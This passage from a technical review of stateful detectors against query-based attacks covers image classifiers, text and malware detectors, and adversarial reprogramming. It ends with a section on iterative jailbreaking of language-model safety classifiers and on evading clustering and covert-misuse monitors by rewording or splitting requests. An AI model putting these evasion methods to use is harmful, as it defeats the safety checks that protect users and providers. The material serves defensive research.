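where n is the number of scores, rₖ is the correlation between the list and a copy of itself shifted by k places, and the sum runs over the shifts that the operator chooses to include. The p-value is the probability of a Q at least this large if the scores were independent. Lee and colleagues flag the group if it is below 0.025.

The following example uses a shift of one place. Both lists contain the same 15 scores, and only the order differs.

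| Scores | r₁ | Q | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.83 | 0.80 | 11.7 | 0.0006 | Attack |
| 0.93, 0.85, 0.84, 0.91, 0.97, 0.92, 0.86, 0.96, 0.90, 0.83, 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87, 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.81 | Innocent |

Short lists give the test too little to work with. Five scores that fall just as steadily have an r₁ of only 0.4 and a p-value of 0.24. Lee and colleagues compared groups of 5, 10 and 15 queries from the Square attack and chose 15 because every attack of that length then fell below the threshold. They set the threshold from these results:

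| p-value threshold | Attacks flagged | Random pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 5% |

A threshold of 0.025 should produce a false alarm rate of about 2.5 percent if the scores are independent. But the detector repeats the test as a group grows, which gives a benign group more chances to be flagged by mistake.

### How well the two phases worked

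Lee and colleagues tested five attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HSJA and Square, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report a true positive rate of 1.00 for every combination of attack and dataset except the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, where it was 0.98. The false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 9 percent on ImageNet. These rates are hard to interpret, as are the Blacklight figures from the same experiment.

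When judged on whole sequences, the detector flagged all 100 attacks on each dataset and none of the 300 innocent sequences, not even the camera stills that Blacklight had flagged.

Those stills came in their original order, whereas the camera pictures in the experiment with the five attacks were shuffled. Shuffling removes any trend in the scores, as in the example above, and so makes false alarms less likely. But one set of camera feeds can't represent every kind of video. If a car drives slowly towards a camera or daylight fades, the scores may drift as they do in an attack.

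Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is too slow to catch the quickest Square attacks. Lee and colleagues also kept only the 50 or so most recently active groups. An attacker who cycled through 60 pictures might therefore push each group out of the detector's memory before it reached 15 queries. The stored windows took up at most 7.5 megabytes and the scores another 17.9, so an operator could keep many more groups, but comparisons would be slower.

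### The OARS test

Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first phase, using HSJA and the Boundary Attack. They used 20 images from each dataset and stopped each attack at 50,000 queries. The noise columns give the range of pixel changes for HSJA and the standard deviation for the Boundary Attack, both on the 255-point scale.

| Attack with OARS | Dataset | Noise, Blacklight | Noise, first phase | Success, Blacklight | Success, first phase |
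|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | CIFAR-10 | ±6.5 | ±13.7 | 0% | 0% |
| HSJA | ImageNet | ±8.1 | ±17.9 | 35% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 4.7 | 8.8 | 55% | 0% |

OARS used roughly twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight, mainly because of the coarser rounding. The random rounding lowered the noise a little because it sometimes made two similar queries look different. OARS then stopped its search too early, at a noise level too low to avoid detection.

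On ImageNet, the new detector did better than Blacklight, which let through 7 and 11 of the 20 attacks. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The CIFAR-10 results don't show which detector is better, because neither attack beat either one.

That is very different from the near-100 percent success first reported for OARS. Feng and colleagues got their highest rates by choosing the best of six attacks. For the two attacks tested here, they reported 50 and 38 percent against Blacklight on ImageNet, close to Lee and colleagues' 35 and 55 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, they reported 82 and 98 percent, and Wang and colleagues reported 100 percent for both.

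Without any detector, HSJA took 20,000 to 24,000 queries in the 2026 test and the Boundary Attack took 30,000 to 35,000, whereas Feng and colleagues' versions needed about 1,000 or fewer on CIFAR-10. Attacks that slow may reach the limit of 50,000 queries if a detector slows them further. Lee and colleagues also write that OARS can succeed against their detector with a great deal of noise, so the zero success rates seem to depend on a perturbation limit that their paper doesn't state. With only 20 pictures tested, the true success rates could also be low rather than zero.

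They did not test the trick they had used against Blacklight, which changes one pixel value in every run of 20 by a full rounding level. With levels 80 wide, this would change a CIFAR-10 image by 3.9 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 2.4 against Blacklight. By the earlier estimates, it should still leave far fewer than 33 matching windows. The larger change may spoil the classifier's answers, but this would need to be tested.

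Nobody has reported an attack on the second phase either. An attacker could try to hide the trend by adding similar pictures with widely varying scores. If these pictures added as much random variation as the trend produces, r₁ in the example would fall from 0.8 to about 0.4 and the p-value would rise to 0.09, high enough to avoid detection. The trend would become detectable again as the group grew, so the attacker would need to keep adding more of these pictures. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD but not this detector.

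### Adding randomness to the input

An operator can also alter each picture at random before processing it. The usual method adds Gaussian noise. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) proposed other changes, including random resized cropping, which cuts out part of the picture and enlarges it to full size.

If the classifier receives a different crop each time, its score changes even when the attacker sends the same picture twice. The attacker then can't tell whether a higher score comes from the latest change or from the crop. Averaging over repeated queries would solve this, but a stateful detector catches repeated queries, so the two defences support each other.

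Cropping has a further advantage against DazzlePatch, because it removes part of the border that makes the queries look different. Ali and colleagues added it to AdvQDet in 2026 and repeated the attack on 200 ImageNet pictures:

| Runs | Largest budget | Success, AdvQDet | Success, with cropping | Queries flagged, AdvQDet | Queries flagged, with cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21% | 11% | 41% | 56% |
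| 10 | 0.05 | 39% | 21.5% | 55% | 69% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49% | 53% | 68% |

The reduction of "up to 26.5%" in the paper's abstract is in percentage points, from 75.5 to 49 percent. Cropping prevented about a third of the successes at the largest budget and about half at the smallest. A Square attack that changed 170 squares at a time also achieved a 49 percent success rate over 22 runs against AdvQDet without cropping, so cropping removed DazzlePatch's advantage but did not make the classifier safe.

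Ali and colleagues then adapted the attack to the cropping. They shrank the shared centre to 130×130 pixels, about a third of the picture, and averaged over 20 borders instead of 3. With 5,000 queries instead of 700, success in a single run rose only from 11 to 17 percent. AdvQDet flagged a smaller share of the queries, 17 percent, but the number flagged per picture rose from about 390 to about 840.

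Randomness usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. A crop can cut off the part that identifies an object, and a user who sends one picture twice may get two different labels. Training the classifier on altered pictures can recover some of the lost accuracy. Ali and colleagues' 2026 tests don't include accuracy on unattacked pictures with cropping on, so an operator would have to measure it before deciding whether the protection is worth the extra errors.

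## Text, malware and language models

Attacks on image classifiers produce near-duplicate queries because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words or program features. A film review either contains a word or doesn't, and Rashid and Such (2023) note in *MalProtect* that an attacker can't change a program's call to the function CreateFile() by 0.05.

The limits on the attacker differ too. An altered picture must stay close to the original to look right to a person, but a malicious program only has to work, and two versions of it can differ in hundreds of features. A detector therefore needs to compare the parts the attacker has to keep: most of the wording in a review, the code that does the harm in malware, and the request itself in a prompt to a language model.

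### Text classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers replace or misspell a few words at a time until the label changes. Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to detect them. This version replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. It then rounds the numbers and hashes overlapping windows of them, as the original does with pixel values. Texts are shorter sequences than images, so the windows are shorter and the fingerprints smaller, but a match still requires more than half of the hash values to agree.

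Li and colleagues ran three attacks on a classifier of film reviews from the website IMDB:

| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Queries flagged | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% | 0% |
| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% | 0% |
| HardLabel | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% | 0% |

Blacklight detected all three attacks at the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49 percent.

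Suppose, for example, a review has 200 words and each window covers ten. Replacing one word changes at most 10 of the 191 windows, or about 5 percent, so the two versions almost always match. An attacker who replaced ten scattered words between queries would change about half the windows and might escape detection. Li and colleagues tried their adaptive attacks only on images, so the zeros in the table apply to attackers who ignore the detector.

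Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues, in *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems*, describe another detector that looks for suspiciously similar sequences of texts, and report a detection rate of over 99.9 percent against several attacks. Successive drafts of the same text from an innocent writer would be a harder test for both detectors than reviews by different people, which contain few near-duplicates.

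### Program bytes as a picture

*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (2022) introduced the malware detector IIoT-SDA, whose name refers to the industrial internet of things. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the detector arranges a program's bytes in a matrix, like the pixels of a picture, and a neural network turns the matrix into an encoding. The network learns from a contrastive loss, as Chen and colleagues' image encoder does, but the loss uses the Mahalanobis distance:

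d(a, b) = √[(a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)]

Here a and b are two encodings, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the encodings varies and which numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each difference by the standard deviation of that number. A difference of 1 counts as 10 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and as 0.1 if the standard deviation is 10. The ordinary ℓ2 distance counts both differences as 1.

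The 2022 paper reports a detection rate of 93.1 percent on malware for ARM processors and attributes part of the performance to the new distance. OARS later evaded the detector. IIoT-SDA also keeps a separate store for each account, so an attacker can avoid every check by sending no more than 11 queries from each account.

The matrix also does not show that one wrong byte can stop a program from running, while a picture with one wrong pixel remains usable.

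### What a malware author can change

Many malware classifiers work with a list of features instead of raw bytes. A feature can be a permission the program requests, a system function it calls or a network address it contacts, and its value is 1 if the program has it and 0 if not. The three datasets that Rashid and Such used have between 10,000 and 58,975 features. The attacker copies features from harmless programs into the malicious one until the classifier accepts it.

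Adding features to a program is fairly easy, because it can contain code that never runs. Removing them is harder, since the program may need them. For Android apps, Rashid and Such let the attacker add requested permissions and hardware requirements but not remove them. The attacker can both add and remove suspicious function calls and network addresses, because encryption can hide the ones the program needs. The attacker cannot change the list of permissions the code uses. In their dataset of Windows programs, the attacker can only add features.

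These rules don't guarantee that an altered program will still work. Rashid and Such cite earlier research in which over 60 percent of the programs altered under such rules ran as expected. They measure their own evasion rates on feature lists, some of which may belong to programs that no longer work.

### MalProtect's indicators

Adding features in bulk makes queries look unrelated. Suppose a malicious program has 60 features and the attacker adds 80 more to each query, with no overlap between the added sets. Any two queries then differ in 160 features. If ordinary programs differ in 100 on average, a distance check won't flag the pair. But the two queries still share the original 60 features, which is three times the normal number if ordinary programs share only 20.

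MalProtect, the detector that Rashid and Such built, therefore combines several indicators:

| Indicator | What MalProtect compares it with | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest stored query | Average distance in the training data | Unusually small |
| Most features shared with any stored query | Average number shared in the training data | Unusually large |
| Number of features | Training data and, separately, stored queries | Unusually large |
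| Auto-encoder's error in reproducing the features | Training data and, separately, stored queries | Unusually large |

The auto-encoder learns from ordinary feature lists, so it makes larger errors on unusual combinations of features. A small model, either a logistic regression or a neural network, turns the scores into a decision. Rashid and Such trained this model on over 1,000 examples recorded with and without an attack in progress.

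MalProtect stores the last 10,000 queries from all users. When it detects an attack, it returns the label "malware", which is the correct answer for a malicious program. An attacker can't easily tell this from an ordinary failed attempt, whereas Blacklight openly refuses queries, which gives the attacker something to learn from. However, a false alarm does more harm to an innocent developer than a refusal would, because the service labels a harmless program as malware.

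### MalProtect against older detectors

Rashid and Such first tested attackers who saw only the classifier's labels. At most about 18 percent of these attacks evaded MalProtect, while over 60 percent evaded three older methods in most cases. When the attacker also had the classifier's training data, the highest evasion rate against MalProtect rose to about 20 percent. The next table gives average evasion rates over six classifiers for this stronger attacker. The figures without a detector are peak values.

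| Dataset | No detector | Distance check | PRADA | Chen and colleagues' method | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo (Android) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN (Android) | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

The older methods were at a disadvantage. The distance check that stands in for Blacklight uses none of its hashing and only flags queries that differ in fewer than ten features. Chen and colleagues' method averages over 50 neighbours, so it is slow to detect attacks, most of which succeed within 100 queries. PRADA's best result, on Windows programs, is weaker than it looks because PRADA also flagged a large share of benign queries.

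It is also unclear how much of MalProtect's success comes from its query history. In both versions of the decision model, the most influential score was the one comparing the auto-encoder's error with the training data. That score requires only the new query and the training data, so a detector that keeps no query history could use it too. Rashid and Such don't report how well the score would work alone.

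They also designed an attack that assumes full knowledge of MalProtect. It adds fewer features at a time and removes some at each step, so that its queries differ from one another but still look ordinary. The evasion rate did not rise significantly, and sometimes fell, probably because the attack removed features that made the program look harmless. They could test this only on the Android datasets, and one failed attack is limited evidence that others would fail.

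False positive rates stayed close to those of the classifier alone, but the benign programs in the test were chosen at random. A developer who submits every new build of one app would instead send programs that share nearly all their features.

Checking a query against 10,000 stored queries took up to 0.6 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number stored, so checking against a million would take about a minute. The reported storage of 0.08 megabytes for 10,000 queries is 8 bytes per query, which is too little to hold a program's features, so the true figure must be higher.

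### Reprogramming a classifier

Adversarial reprogramming makes someone else's classifier do a different task. The attacker might place a 200×200 medical picture in the middle of a 224×224 image and fill the border with a pattern. The attacker also assigns new meanings to the classifier's labels, so that "goldfish" or "tench", for instance, stands for a type of skin cancer. The same pattern has to work for every medical picture. To find it, the attacker estimates gradients from clusters of similar queries, much as in NES.

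In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), Zheng, Feng and colleagues applied Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector to this attack. They trained a new encoder on ImageNet pictures, kept the number of neighbours at 50, and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The table gives four of their results for AlexNet. In the rows marked "substitute", the attacker computes the border on another network, then refines it on the target. Accuracy is the share of medical pictures that the reprogrammed classifier labels correctly.

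| Medical task | Starting point | Queries | Matches | Share of possible matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | Random | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86% | 79.3% |
| Eye disease | Substitute | 14,400 | 208 | 74% | 80.0% |
| Skin lesions | Random | 51,480 | 980 | 97% | 79.7% |
| Skin lesions | Substitute | 4,680 | 78 | 85% | 78.7% |

The detector can report at most one match per 51 queries. Across all tests, it reported 83 to 97 percent of the possible matches when the attacker started from a random border, and 68 to 89 percent when the attacker used a substitute. The substitute helps the attacker more than these percentages show. In the skin task, it cut the number of banned accounts from 980 to 78 with almost no loss of accuracy.

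The reported query counts may be too low. For skin lesions with a random start, the count equals 66 queries for each of the 780 test pictures. But the paper describes computing the border in ten passes over 7,800 training pictures, which would take 5.1 million queries, a hundred times the reported number. If the attack does need that many queries, the attacker would also lose far more accounts.

Near-duplicates can't explain all the matches. In the "substitute" rows, the attacker sends only six queries about each picture, so most of a query's 50 neighbours must be different medical pictures with a similar border. Zheng and colleagues trained their encoder to treat pictures of the same class as alike, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs to treat altered copies of one picture as alike. A clinic that sends thousands of skin photographs for an honest purpose might therefore cause false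 alarms at a much higher rate than the 0.1 percent measured on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues also assumed unlimited memory and did not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

### Repeated probing of language models

Language model providers use safety classifiers to block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a request through, and some attackers find one by revising a prompt many times and checking which versions the classifier blocks. A classifier that evaluates each prompt separately can't detect this pattern.

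Similarity between prompts is harder to interpret than similarity between images. Two people can ask for the same thing without sharing any important words, so comparing wording would miss paraphrases. Comparing meaning catches them, but innocent users also send many requests with the same meaning. Thousands of students may ask for help with the same homework problem, and someone whose legitimate question gets blocked will often reword it and try again, as an attacker would. The detector therefore has to judge the purpose of a group of prompts as well as their similarity.

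Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a detector that does this in two stages. They took the design from a monitor that other researchers built earlier that year to catch cyberattacks split across many accounts.

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The prompt joins the most similar existing group if the cosine similarity to that group's average is at least 0.6. Otherwise it starts a new group. The groups cover all users.
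2. When a group reaches five prompts, a second language model reads a sample of them, starting with any that the ordinary classifier blocked. If it judges the group harmful, the service blocks every later prompt that joins it.

Five prompts are few enough for one person's retries to set off a review, so false alarms depend heavily on the second model's judgement.

Sabolić and colleagues ran two existing attacks, each with 35 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful when the classifier let the request through:

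| Attack | Query limit per request | Success, each prompt judged alone | Success, groups judged too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

With 35 requests, a 9 percent success rate is three successes, and zero successes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8 percent. These runs included no innocent traffic.

In a separate test with real prompts from public chat collections, the detector blocked 3.5 percent of innocent prompts, compared with 0.35 percent for the classifier alone. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be wrongly blocked about twice every three days, rather than once every two weeks. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second model could lower the rate, and note that results may differ on a provider's own traffic. They also found that attackers who adapt to this kind of monitoring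 can get past it.

Sabolić and colleagues briefly describe two related monitoring methods that Anthropic has published. Clio groups millions of conversations by topic so that analysts can see patterns of use. Hierarchical summarisation examines individual users' activity for signs of harm.

A user can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions that have little in common, which leaves no near-duplicates to find. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, address this by keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. With every new query, they use a language model to judge from the saved prompts together whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

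Judging the saved prompts together, instead of each prompt alone, raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen innocent one, and guessing gives 0.5. Even at 0.86, the detector ranks the innocent user as more suspicious in about one pair in seven. The method also requires the provider to link all of a person's queries.
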